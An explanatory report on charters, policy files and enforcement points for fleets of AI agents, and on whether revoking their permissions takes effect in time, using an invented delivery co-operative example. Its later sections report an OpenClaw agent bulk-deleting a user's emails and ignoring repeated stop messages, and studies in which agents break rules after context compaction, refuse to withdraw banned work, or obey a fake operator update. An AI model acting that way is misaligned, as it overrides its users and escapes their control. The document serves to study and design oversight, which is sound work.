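# Public charters and revocable policy files for AI agents, and whether people can revoke in time

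## What a charter for AI agents is, and what can be revoked

A charter for AI agents is a public document, written for people to read, that sets out what a group of AI agents may do, who decides, and how the rules change or end. An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as sending messages, running code or paying bills, with little step-by-step direction. A fleet is a group of agents that one organisation or community runs under common rules. Charters address the old political question of who makes the rules for a shared enterprise. They also address the technical problem that agents act faster than people decide, so agents may already have used a permission by the time people withdraw it.

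Under the law of agency, which governs one person acting for another, someone who ends an agent's authority may still be bound by what the agent does next if the other party had no notice of the change. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite the English case of *Drew v Nunn* (1879) for this, and argue that ordinary notice cannot keep pace with an AI agent that deals with many parties at machine speed. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described a machine whose action is so "fast and irrevocable" that its user lacks the data to intervene in time. In July 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. IT Brew reported in *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* that the act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means of halting them.

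### Agents, tool calls and credentials

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) defines agents by their capacity to decide and act "with limited human supervision". An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, that takes in and produces text. Other software turns that output into action. Six government cyber-security agencies from five countries list the remaining parts in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026): tools, outside sources of data, a memory and planning routines. Some agents can also create other agents to handle parts of a job.

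A tool is a function that a service makes available to agents, such as looking up an order, sending an email or releasing a payment. In the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside services, every tool has a name and a schema, a formal list of the inputs it expects. A tool call is one request to use a tool with those inputs filled in, such as the payee, amount and reference for a payment. The model chooses which tool to call and when. The protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but it does not prescribe how. Stopping to ask a person about every call would defeat most of the purpose of a fleet of agents.

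A credential is a digital token or key that a service accepts as proof that an agent may act. Under the Model Context Protocol, credentials accompany each request rather than the connection as a whole, so the service can check them every time. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey, distinguishes the availability of a tool, which determines what an agent can invoke, from authorisation, which determines what it is allowed to do. Agents can also delegate, passing some of their permission to another agent or program when they hand it work. The recipient may hold its own credential, which makes the permission harder to revoke later.

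An effect is a change an agent makes in the outside world, such as a completed payment or a deleted file. It may happen some time after the tool call that causes it, because the service may queue the request or wait for another system. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls the last point at which a system can withhold an effect the "commit boundary". Much of the difficulty with revocation arises between the moment an agent receives permission and that boundary.

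### From charter to refusal

A charter is written for people, so its clauses can use words such as "reasonable" that people know how to argue about. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises teams to decide before deployment who owns a system of agents, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. A charter is a natural place to publish these decisions.

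A policy file states a charter's rules precisely enough for software to apply them. Each version is numbered, so anyone can establish which text was in force on a given day. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes one format, with allow and deny rules, obligations and requirements for evidence. Software can validate such a file, and an operator can link it to the checks that run while the agent works.

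Neither document can stop an agent by itself. An agent can read a rule and still break it, by mistake or because an attacker has planted instructions in an email it reads. Reliably blocking an action requires an enforcement point, which is software outside the agent that the action must pass through and that can refuse it. In NIST's glossary, a policy decision point computes whether the applicable policies allow a request, and a policy enforcement point carries out that decision. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision if a system checks permissions once at start-up instead of at each call. They describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, whose owners evaluated its permissions only when they first deployed it. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the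 agent's workflow inherits all of that access and can approve payments without setting off an alert.

A rule's limits can also be lost when the system turns the policy into a credential. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one recipient, Alice, and the policy records both limits correctly. The system then issues a credential that gives the agent general permission to send mail. The mail service verifies that the credential is genuine and has no basis for refusing a message to Bob. Zhou and Zhang conclude that the credentials and checks may allow less than the approved policy does, even if that prevents some useful work, but must never allow more.

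### An invented example: the delivery co-operative

The following example and its figures are invented. A delivery co-operative runs a fleet of 60 agents that book couriers, answer customers, order supplies and pay bills. Each agent takes 4 outside actions a minute, so the fleet takes 240. One action in 20 is irreversible, or 12 a minute. The co-operative can undo the others if it acts in time, for instance by cancelling a booking.

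Clause 7 of the co-operative's charter forbids any supplier payment above 500 euros without the approval of two named members. The policy file expresses this as a condition on the payment tool, which requires two approvals from a fixed list of people when the payee is a supplier and the amount exceeds 500 euros. An enforcement point between the agents and the bank lets a payment of 480 euros through but holds one of 620 euros until both members agree. In Zhou and Zhang's terms, the agents hold a grant, which is a part of the members' authority delegated under stated conditions, and the two members supply an approval, which is an explicit confirmation for a sensitive operation.

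Software will apply Clause 7 exactly as written, and the clause limits each payment but not the total. All 60 agents could pay the same supplier 500 euros each, 30,000 euros in total, and still comply. Zhou and Zhang note the same weakness in a smaller setting, where a user wants one item, an agent delegates the purchase to two others with a limit of one item each, and the user ends up with two.

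Some time later the members decide to withdraw the agents' permission to pay one particular supplier, whatever the amount.

### Four meanings of revocation

Revocation means withdrawing a rule, a permission or a running task before it would otherwise end. People also use the word for reversing an effect, but the exact term for restoring an earlier state after an effect is rollback. Rollback can also mean returning to an earlier version of a rule, which moves no money. The members' decision could involve any of these acts.

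| What people revoke | What it would mean in the co-operative | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | Members amend the charter and policy file to bar payments to the supplier | Credentials and stored decisions from before the change |
| A permission | The enforcement point or the bank stops accepting the agents' authority to pay that supplier | Requests that another system has already accepted |
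| A running task | Software cancels payment jobs that are under way | Instructions already with the bank, and work that other agents have taken on |
| An effect | The bank or the supplier returns the money | Anything the supplier did on the strength of the payment |

To withdraw a rule, the members vote and someone publishes a new version of the policy file. This changes what should be allowed, but it does not cancel credentials the co-operative has already issued or update enforcement points that still hold the old version. Cancelling a credential, in turn, does not withdraw the rule that justified it. If the co-operative cancels a credential because a thief has copied it, an administrator can properly issue another the same afternoon.

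The first difficulty in withdrawing a permission is specifying exactly which one. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for revoking permission among agents that delegate to one another, requires this to be settled before anyone chooses how to communicate the revocation. Suppose a purchasing agent has delegated payments to a second agent, which also holds valid permission from the accounts team. Cutting off everything downstream of the purchasing agent would stop legitimate work, but cutting off only the purchasing agent could leave its delegate able to pay. If the aim is to stop payments to one supplier, cancelling the whole payment credential would leave every other supplier unpaid too. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) also distinguishes ending an agent's active session from the larger step of removing its identity and entitlements altogether. An agent that has only lost its session may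 keep its registration and the trust of other systems.

The instruction to revoke then has to arrive and take effect. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) lists six stages. The issuer records the revocation and queues it for sending. The receiving side acknowledges it and stores it. Every gateway, meaning every enforcement point that might honour the old permission, then installs the refusal. In the final stage, no forbidden effect occurs during a stated period. A dashboard that turns green at the acknowledgement shows only that the message was delivered, and an agent may still be able to pay through a gateway that the message never reached.

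**Stopping a running task.** A refusal in force at every gateway still applies only to requests that have not yet passed through one. Zhou and Zhang observe that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and that preventing it requires the co-operation of the service carrying it out. A related problem arises when an agent reads an approval and acts on it later. Suppose the two members approve a payment of 620 euros, the agent prepares it, and one of them then withdraws approval. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service recheck the approval at the commit boundary. Without that check, the payment goes out and the service reports success.

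An AI agent's task can still have effects after it appears to have stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains what each sign of stopping establishes. An acknowledged cancellation shows only that some endpoint accepted or attempted the request, and a process exit shows only that one process ended. A revoked token shows that its issuer no longer honours it, but credentials derived from it may still work, and work already accepted may continue. The paper gives a case in which a controller observes all of these signs but would be wrong to conclude that the danger is over. Before the shutdown, the agent had placed a message in a queue and reserved something with an outside provider, and a remote worker can still pick up the message and put the reservation into effect.

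**Reversing an effect.** Stopping the fleet does not reverse payments that have already gone through, and Zhu and Wang expressly exclude rollback from what their method certifies. In a hypothetical case from a Gulf News opinion article, a business that has stopped its agent would still have to find out whether a payment was pending, was completed or could still be stopped. If the connection to the bank times out, blocking a second attempt does not reveal whether the first one succeeded, and Zhou and Zhang advise keeping the request on record as unresolved until the bank confirms the outcome. Some effects cannot be reversed at all, such as the disclosure of information that a recipient has already received.

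A successful rollback also offers no protection if the earlier steps are missing. The bank might reverse the payment to the supplier at noon, but an agent that still has its permission and the invoice on its list could pay the invoice again a minute later.

The value of being able to revoke a permission depends on how quickly the revocation takes effect. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can outpace human monitoring. The co-operative's fleet takes 240 actions for every minute its members spend noticing a problem, agreeing on a response and putting the refusal into place. Few of those actions will concern the supplier in question, so what matters is the number of wrong ones. That number can't exceed the fleet's exposure, which is the number of actions it can take between the first wrong action and the moment no more wrong actions can follow. For the members,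 a refusal is fast enough if it takes effect before an agent commits a payment they have decided to forbid or, failing that, while someone can still get the money back.

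## What charters and policy files contain, and who may amend them

Before the co-operative's members can withdraw anything, they need to know which document governs the payment and whether they have the power to change it. Organisations call such documents constitutions, specifications, policies or charters, but the name does not reliably show who can change them. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for agents that help run buildings, defines a constitution strictly. It must bind every agent admitted to the group, regardless of who built the agent, and govern how people make, amend and repeal lesser rules. Amending it must take a more demanding procedure than changing an ordinary rule, and machinery separate from the agents must enforce it while they run. Most published designs fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

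### Documents the public can read but not amend

The best-known documents come from the companies that train the models. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the latest version on 29 October 2026. This version groups the guidance under five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. The Spec also ranks instructions by authority. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the levels since September 2025 have been, from highest to lowest, root (which nobody can override in a conversation), system, developer, user and guideline.

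OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, and that a broad group from across the company approves the final text. The public can comment but cannot vote, and the company reports making many changes in response to comments. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the October revision moved the principle that a model should control and disclose its side effects to the user level. Under the scheme OpenAI described in March, an explicit instruction can override a user-level default. Organisations that run agents on OpenAI's models had no vote on this change, although it bears directly on irreversible actions. They can see it in the change log OpenAI publishes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar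 in philosophy and in practice.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude and names Claude as its primary audience, whereas OpenAI writes its Spec mainly for people. Anthropic relies heavily on explaining its reasons, while OpenAI combines general principles with fixed rules and short examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers. Anthropic has waived its copyright in the constitution, so the co-operative could copy and rewrite it, but doing so would not change the text that Anthropic uses in training.

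More than a dozen outsiders reviewed Claude's constitution, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One of them, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic does not regard it as a constitution in the legal sense, with authority flowing from the governed. *Positive Alignment* (2026) reports that the Collective Intelligence Project, working with Anthropic, recruited a demographically representative group of a thousand people to draft a public constitution, which was then used to fine-tune a language model. Drafting a text once, however, gives people less power than a standing right to amend it.

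Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, objects that the same firm trains a model, owns its infrastructure and revises the rules on its own. She points to Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions and received more than $200 million. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board. That case concerns human speech, but a charter for AI agents would have the same weakness if its reviewers had no say over its text.

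A fleet's charter sits on top of the developer's document, so the co-operative can narrow what its agents do but can't lift the developer's hard limits. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not yet fully behave as the documents describe.

### Instruction files and the right to merge

Programmers who work with agents often keep plain-language instructions for them in the project's repository, where software records every change to the files. AGENTS.md is a common name for the instruction file. It is ordinary text with no required fields, so one file may contain only the command for running tests, while another may contain a set of rules about governance. Anyone with access to the repository can read it.

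Some groups now use these files for their own governance. Fruit Haven Ecovillage's *GitHub CMS*, an editing page, lists the community's purpose charter, membership agreement and exit protocol, and warns that governance changes need the proposal and version-history records that AGENTS.md requires. The software project gzkit keeps a charter, an AGENTS.md that it calls the agent contract, and a separate machine-readable manifest. Its *GovZero Charter v6* also restricts the words a person can use to close a piece of work. They can use "Completed", or set phrases for partial and dropped work that must include a reason, but not "approve" or "sign off". Software can recognise fixed phrases, and using them avoids later disputes over whether a remark such as "looks fine" was an approval.

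Anyone who can merge changes into the official copy of an instruction file can amend it. Unless someone prevents it, that may include the agent the file is supposed to govern. Branch protection, a setting on many repositories, blocks a change until specified people have approved it. *Governance Domain*, the company Alavida's own documentation, ranks the instruction file as the softest of its controls and branch protection as the hardest. Using both stops the agent from rewriting the file, though the agent might still ignore it. In an experiment on Fablepool, every amendment is a proposed change to a repository, and automatic checks block it if it fails its quorum or voting threshold. Such checks are only as secure as the administrator's account, since an administrator can usually switch them off.

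### Policy Cards, numbered clauses and Clause 7

A Policy Card, the format proposed by Mavračić, has ten required sections. The first, "meta", gives the card's name, version, owner and creation date, and can also give the dates when the card takes effect and expires. "Scope" names the application, its stakeholders and the jurisdictions, and "applicable policies" lists the laws and internal rules the card is based on. "Controls" contains the card's own rules. Each rule specifies an actor, an action, a target and a condition, and either allows the action, denies it or requires escalation, which holds the action until a person approves it.

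In Mavračić's example for a bank, the agent may pay up to 2,000 pounds without asking if the identity check has succeeded, the risk score is below 0.70, the payee is familiar and nothing else raises concern. It must escalate a payment of 1,000 pounds or more to a new payee, and it must refuse if a sanctions check finds a match. These selected rules show how gaps and overlaps arise. A payment of 2,500 pounds to a familiar payee, with no warning signs, matches none of them. A payment to an account flagged as a money mule's can meet the conditions for both "allow" and "deny". An operator therefore needs a default for actions that no rule covers and an order of precedence for those that several cover. The cautious choices are to refuse by default and to give "deny" precedence over the other effects.

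An exception suspends a rule for a limited time and must include the approver's name, a reason and a duration. In a medical triage example, a remote clinic may depart from the usual rules for 12 hours if two people approve. A duration is a number followed by m, h, d or y, so the operator needs to decide whether "6m" means six minutes or six months.

The "obligations" section lists things the agent must always do, such as notifying customers about fees. "Monitoring" specifies what evidence to log, how long to keep it and how often someone reviews it. The bank keeps the risk score, the identity-check result and the identifier of the rule applied for 90 days, and reviews its detectors every 14 days. The "KPIs and thresholds" section sets targets and lists failures that trigger an immediate review, including an override without two people's approval. "Change management" covers sign-off for new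 versions, "assurance mapping" links the card to outside standards, and "references" points to related documents. A validator rejects a card if a section is missing or if the operator would delete logs before the next review. It does not check whether the rules are sensible, so a complete card that allowed every payment could pass.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) starts from the charter instead. Its template has twelve numbered clauses, each described as a policy object that software will read. Under one clause, a governance council decides the value above which a person must review an action, which irreversible actions always need review, and which conditions trip an automatic breaker for each fleet. Another bars an agent from passing on a right it lacks. Every tool call goes through an enforcement point, which records its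 decision whether or not the action proceeds. A refusal rate of zero is a reason to escalate, presumably because it may mean the enforcement point isn't checking the calls.

Software can apply some of these clauses much more easily than others. It can check a payment against a limit, but a clause requiring the council to meet monthly doesn't control any tool call. The template requires an annual review and a record of every revision but doesn't specify who votes on amendments or by what majority, so an organisation that adopts it would have to add those rules.

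The co-operative can take its prose from a charter and its structure from a Policy Card. A fuller draft of Clause 7, with invented figures, might read:

> 7. Payments to suppliers. (a) No agent may pay a supplier more than 500 euros unless two members named in Schedule A approve the payment. (b) The same applies to any payment that would take the fleet's total to one supplier above 2,000 euros in 24 hours. (c) An approval covers one payee, one amount and one invoice, and lapses after 24 hours. (d) Any one member named in Schedule A may suspend payments to a supplier, but two must agree to lift the suspension. (e) Only a general meeting may amend this clause, by two-thirds of the votes cast. No agent may amend or reinterpret it.

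The corresponding policy record needs three rules:

| Rule | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| C7-DENY | The payee is a supplier under suspension | Deny |
| C7-HOLD | The payee is a supplier not under suspension; the payment exceeds 500 euros or takes the 24-hour total above 2,000 euros; fewer than two named members have given a valid approval | Require escalation |
| C7-ALLOW | The payee is a supplier not under suspension, and either the payment is within both limits or two named members have given a valid approval | Allow |

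Every supplier payment matches exactly one of these rules, so no rule needs precedence over another. Paragraph (b) adds the limit on the total that the original clause lacked. If agents pay one supplier 500 euros at a time, the first four payments reach 2,000 euros and the fifth waits for approval. The limit works only if the enforcement point adds each payment to the total before releasing it, since otherwise all 60 agents could check the same old total at once. The members also have to decide who counts as a supplier. The safer definition covers every payee except those on a list of exemptions, so that an agent can't avoid the limit by creating a new payee. Paragraph (e) belongs under change management because it governs people who alter the record rather than agents that make payments.

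### Fixed code or an interpreting agent

Software can also run a community's rule-making procedure. PolicyKit, which Amy Zhang, Grant Hugh and Michael Bernstein introduced in 2020, lets members of an online community write a policy as a short program. When someone attempts an action, such as posting a message, the program runs the community's procedure, perhaps a vote or a randomly chosen jury, and the action goes ahead only if it passes. Policies can also govern changes to policies, so the amendment rules are code too. But members who can't read code have to trust someone else's explanation of what it does.

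Nathan Schneider, who studies online communities, long argued for fixed software of this kind. In *Governable Spaces*, he describes an "implicit feudalism" online, a technical and cultural bias towards building communities as fiefdoms under nearly all-powerful administrators. With collaborators at the research group Metagov, he developed "modular politics" as a remedy. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, a February 2026 essay, he restates the case for fixed software and explains why he is reluctantly moving away from it.

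Schneider distinguishes deterministic procedures, which always give the same output for the same input, from nondeterministic ones, which depend on judgement. In a majority election 51 per cent of the vote always wins, but nobody can be certain how a judge will rule. Working systems mix the two, and Schneider asks which should hold the administrator's powers at the base of the system. Modular politics gives those powers to deterministic software. Members can then attach a module to the administrator's rights that lets them remove an administrator by referendum, or one that leaves the decision to a randomly selected panel. These modules may leave room for judgement, but the software beneath them must be deterministic. Users can trust rigid software to follow its rules rather than the wishes of interested parties, and without it power passes to whoever has the skills to run the server. Schneider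 has seen some of this at Social.coop, a democratically run social media server whose technical team sometimes carries out members' decisions slowly or not at all.

He changed his mind partly for practical reasons. Building his own version, Modpol, made him appreciate how simple hierarchy is. Decidim, a modular platform for citizen participation, depends on the rare government willing to cede power, and organisations built on Aragon, its blockchain counterpart, have been gamed and hacked. He also objects on principle. When rules are clear, someone will find a way to follow them while defeating their purpose. Fixed procedures don't teach leadership or good judgement, and technical experts regain power once the modules become complicated.

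Two developments suggested an alternative. Anthropic was guiding Claude with a long, readable essay rather than a list of commands, and users of an agent called OpenClaw were letting it manage computer systems from plain-language requests, sometimes with chaotic results. Schneider proposes that each community write its constitution in ordinary language and give it to an agent with administrative powers. The constitution can set a voting threshold and describe the community's values, and the agent works out how to apply both using the platform's existing features, so nobody has to write a module.

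Schneider concedes that an interpreting agent is unpredictable. The same prompt can produce different outputs, and biases from training may undermine the agent's neutrality. He also cites Metagov research suggesting that AI in governance may simply shift people's effort to managing the bots. He replies that a well-written constitution could compensate for the biases, though he offers no test of this, and that a community can add fixed checks, such as a supermajority vote that overrides the agent. The fixed checks are the stronger reply, but they bring back part of modular politics. For the override to work against an agent that has gone wrong, something other than the agent has to count the votes and carry out the result.

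*Governance Constitution* (Schneider, 2026) is a prototype set of rules for a bot that helps govern a server on the social network Mastodon. An amendment takes at least ten days of discussion and three Agree votes for every Disagree. If anyone casts a Block, a vote that signals fundamental disagreement, the proposal needs nine Agree votes for every Disagree or Block. An amendment with 30 votes for and 9 against would pass, but if a tenth opponent cast a Block it would need 90. There is no quorum because the high ratios are meant to do a similar job, but three Agree votes and one Disagree could still amend the constitution of a server with thousands of members. The draft also says that abstentions count towards a quorum, though it sets none. That contradiction is harmless, but an agent might interpret a similar one in a voting threshold differently on different days. In a crisis the server's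 administrator keeps ultimate technical control, which is the power that modular politics was meant to constrain.

Two days later Schneider replaced the program with one whose agent took all its governance rules from the constitution, not from code, and used fixed tools for arithmetic, dates and random choices. For testing, Schneider substituted a constitution under which one administrator makes every decision and can amend the text at any time (Schneider 2026, *Community Governance Constitution*). The same software could therefore serve a democracy or a dictatorship. The fixed tools are the part worth copying for Clause 7. An agent can help members argue about whether an unusual payee is a supplier, but ordinary code should add up the payments and count the approvals.

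### How the designs provide for withdrawal

| Design | Who writes and amends it | Who can read it | Precision | Provision for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's constitution or specification | The company, after outside comment | Anyone | Mostly principles, with some fixed rules | Guidance on how the model should respond to human correction |
| Instruction file | Whoever can merge changes | Anyone with access to the repository | Whatever the author chooses | None unless the author adds it |
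| Policy Card | The operator | Whoever the operator chooses | Conditions that software can test | Optional end date, expiring exceptions and a plan for backing out |
| Charter template | A council and an officer | Whoever the organisation chooses | Prose with values to fill in | Authority to halt any system, and automatic breakers |
| PolicyKit | Members, under their own policies | Members, if they can read code | Executable code | Repeal through the community's coded procedure |
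| Constitutional agent | Members or an administrator, as the text provides | Members | Plain language that an agent interprets | In Schneider's first draft, a two-thirds vote to halt or reverse the bot's actions |

The developers' documents address the model's conduct. Infobae reports that the October Spec adds explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. Under Microsoft's September 2026 code of conduct, a model should let a user turn it off, according to the Harvard Gazette. A fleet's owner still needs a procedure that works when the model does not co-operate. The two-thirds vote in Schneider's draft takes effect as soon as it passes, but he sets no deadline for holding it, and even an urgent proposal needs two days of discussion.

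Stanger describes a way for authority to end without a vote. Her example is an AI system that answers questions about a county historical society's records, an idea she credits to Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green of the University of Oxford. Its charter runs for three years, and the system retires unless the society's board renews the charter. The whole charter is thus a lease, a permission that ends by itself unless someone renews it, which protects a community that forgets to review the system. Three years is far too long to stop a bad payment, however, so the co-operative would also need much shorter leases on individual permissions.

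### Making a public file checkable

A member who wants to hold the co-operative to Clause 7 has to find out which version was in force and who approved it. CFI.co, a financial publisher, has tried to make its own rules checkable in this way, with a governance file that binds both staff and AI. Michael (2026) explains in *A Letter from the Publisher* that AI systems help with research, drafting and checking under the file but may not sign, edit or reinterpret it. He argues that people reinterpret a rule they cannot amend, usually out of sight, so amendments should be open, written and dated.

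A publisher can number each version and keep a change log, which records how that version differs from earlier ones. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's exact contents, so changing even one comma produces a different code. As Michael acknowledges, a matching hash shows that nobody has changed the document, but not that the document is wise or that anyone follows it. It guards against a quiet rewrite only if readers can get the hash from somewhere the publisher doesn't control, because whoever can replace a file on a website can also replace the hash beside it. CFI.co's *Governance* says the company served its proofs only from its own site until 19 August 2026, when it added copies to a public repository.

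CFI.co publishes a digital signature, which shows that the holder of a particular key endorsed its file, and a timestamp on a public blockchain, which shows that the file existed by a certain time. Neither record alone establishes both facts. CFI.co also requires the director and at least one of the other two principals as signatories. When it adopted the file on 1 August, the publisher entered the second principal's name on that person's written authority, which a separate signed statement supports. CFI.co does not offer the statement as evidence that two people exercised independent judgement. One of its four keys is on a server, and one person holds two of the other three. The co-operative should require the two approvals under Clause 7 to come from two people with keys on separate devices, because otherwise one stolen laptop could supply both.

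CFI.co keeps old versions of its rules online, and every article published since 1 August carries the version and hash of the rules in force when it was published. A fleet could label its payments the same way. Mavračić has operators register a Policy Card's version and hash before deployment, and an enforcement point could attach both to each payment it allows. Members could then judge a disputed payment against the exact text that applied.

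CFI.co's agents carry their own copies of the rules, and the file set a deadline of 7 August, five working days away, for updating them. The governance page still listed that work as unfinished, although it also records a change made on 19 August. The agents might therefore still have had the old rules after readers could verify the exact text of the new ones.

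## How a written rule comes to bind an agent

The co-operative can give its agents the text of Clause 7, usually in an instruction file, and rely on the model to follow it. It can also set up an enforcement point outside the model to refuse payments that break the clause.

### Rules in the model's context

A model produces each step from its context, the text available to it at that point, which includes the task, any instruction files, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. A rule in the context makes a forbidden action less likely but can't prevent it, and the rule has no effect once it is no longer in the context. Because a context has a maximum length, agents on long jobs periodically compact it by replacing older text with a short summary.

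Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", lost control of an OpenClaw agent in February 2026. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, she explained that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It began deleting emails in bulk. At 6:00 pm she asked it what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails before she killed its processes.

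The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this account to Yue, including the explanation that compaction was the cause. She had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. PC Gamer quotes a reply to her posts that claimed the single word "stop" would have aborted the task. Her screenshots show only longer messages. If the reply is right, the agent had a working stop command, but Yue did not know the exact wording. The agent later reported saving the approval rule to its memory as a "hard rule", but this is still only text for the model to read.

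Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured the effect of compaction in 1,323 simulated sessions with seven models. In the basic test, an agent received a rule, worked through routine tasks and then got a request that the rule forbade. No agent broke the rule while it was still in full view. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30 per cent of sessions, and the two worst models did so in 59 per cent. For a limit on purchases above 100 dollars, the tested rule most like Clause 7, violations rose by 43 percentage points. Agents broke 38 per cent of the rules that the summary had dropped and none that it had kept. Chen deliberately made the summaries short, so these figures do not predict the failure rate in ordinary use.

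The rule's location also mattered. In a smaller test, the software preserved the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was there. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry. Chen's remedy is to copy the rule back into the context word for word after every compaction. This eliminated violations in the main tests, but in a harder test, a fake operator update still led agents to break the restored rule in 17 per cent of cases.

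### How reliably agents follow rule files

On real software projects, agents often fail to follow the rules in their instruction files. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) took such files from 268 repositories and examined the changes that coding agents later made there. They used a model to turn the instructions into small test scripts, and could check 2,053 instructions this way. Average compliance was 59.8 per cent, but agents followed 54.4 per cent of the instructions every time and 37.3 per cent never. Many instructions were tested on three changes or fewer, though the split persists among those tested on at least five. A manual check of a sample also found that only 71.3 per cent of the scripts tested the instruction faithfully. If the pattern holds for other kinds of work, a few trial runs should reveal many of the rules that a fleet of agents ignores.

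Agents find rules that require restraint much harder to follow than rules that add a step. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four coding agents 106 tasks from open-source projects that restrict AI contributions. Some rules added a step, such as running tests or disclosing the use of AI. Others required restraint, by banning AI contributions or reserving a step for a person. Without help, no agent ever obeyed a rule of restraint, partly because agents opened the relevant policy file in only 3.5 per cent of runs. Even when the researchers quoted the ban in a file that the agents load automatically, three of the four never refused the work, and the fourth refused in 3 of 30 runs.

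The researchers then told agents which rule they had broken and asked them to fix the violation. Agents that had skipped required tests ran them in at least 90 per cent of cases, but agents that had ignored a ban withdrew their work in at most 23 per cent, and the one built on GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, never did. Clause 7 is a rule of restraint, because it requires an agent to stop and wait for two people. The evidence on rules that reserve a step for a person is limited to nine or ten usable runs per agent. Only one agent improved after feedback on these rules, in three runs out of nine. Yang and colleagues conclude that to enforce such rules, a project must put the control outside the agent.

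Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on 500 programming tasks. Agents that had to find the project's rules themselves broke 43.1 per cent of the rules that applied. Giving them a file listing the rules reduced this to about 34 per cent.

Chen's agents, by contrast, obeyed every rule they could see. They had one short rule and a single request that plainly broke it, whereas the coding agents had long lists of rules and a job to finish. A delivery fleet's work is more like that of the coding agents. But many of the coding rules are about style or documentation, and a model might treat a payment limit more seriously. An instruction file is still worth having, because it reduces the number of bad requests that reach the outside check.

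### One payment, step by step

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes an outside check of the same name, a proxy program that sits between agents and the services they use and passes on only the calls it allows. The person or organisation whose authority the agent exercises signs a mandate, which contains a set of grants. Each grant has the form g = (τ, Π, κ, q), where τ is the tool and Π is a set of conditions on its inputs, such as a maximum amount. The oversight class, κ, is "auto", "confirm" or "forbid", and q is an optional quota, such as a limit on total spending.

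Suppose the co-operative gives an agent two grants for paying suppliers. Grant 1 is "auto", covers payments up to 500 euros and has a quota of 2,000 euros. Grant 2 is "confirm" and covers any amount. The agent now requests a payment of 620 euros. The request goes to the proxy, where the policy decision point applies this function:

```
δ(c, M) = PERMIT     if some grant g is admissible for c and κ = auto
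          ESCALATE   if some grant g is admissible for c and κ = confirm
          DENY       otherwise
```

In this function, δ is the decision and c is the call, including its inputs and circumstances. M is the chain of mandates from the signatory to this agent, including any delegation. A grant is admissible if the signatures are valid, the mandate is in force, the tool matches, every condition holds and the quota has not run out. The payment of 620 euros fails Grant 1 but satisfies Grant 2, so the result is ESCALATE. A payment of 480 euros gets PERMIT until the quota runs out, and ESCALATE after that. An unknown tool or an expired mandate gets DENY.

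The enforcement point then forwards a permitted call to the bank and blocks a denied one. It holds an escalated call while a person looks at the payment and the part of the mandate that triggered the review. The proxy logs the call, the version of the mandate and the result of each condition. Each log entry includes a hash of the one before, so a later deletion or edit breaks the chain of hashes. A dishonest operator could still suppress recent entries before an outside timestamp fixes them.

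The function does not quite express Clause 7. "Confirm" requires a person's confirmation, but the formula does not check for two confirmations. A "forbid" grant does not override an "auto" grant that covers the same call, so members suspending a supplier would have to change the "auto" grant as well. Each mandate also names one agent. If all 60 agents had mandates with separate quotas of 2,000 euros, together they could pay one supplier 120,000 euros without approval. Racioppi lists the interaction between quotas and delegation as an open design question. Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi has published targets for its speed and reliability but no results.

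### Rules that depend on earlier steps or other agents

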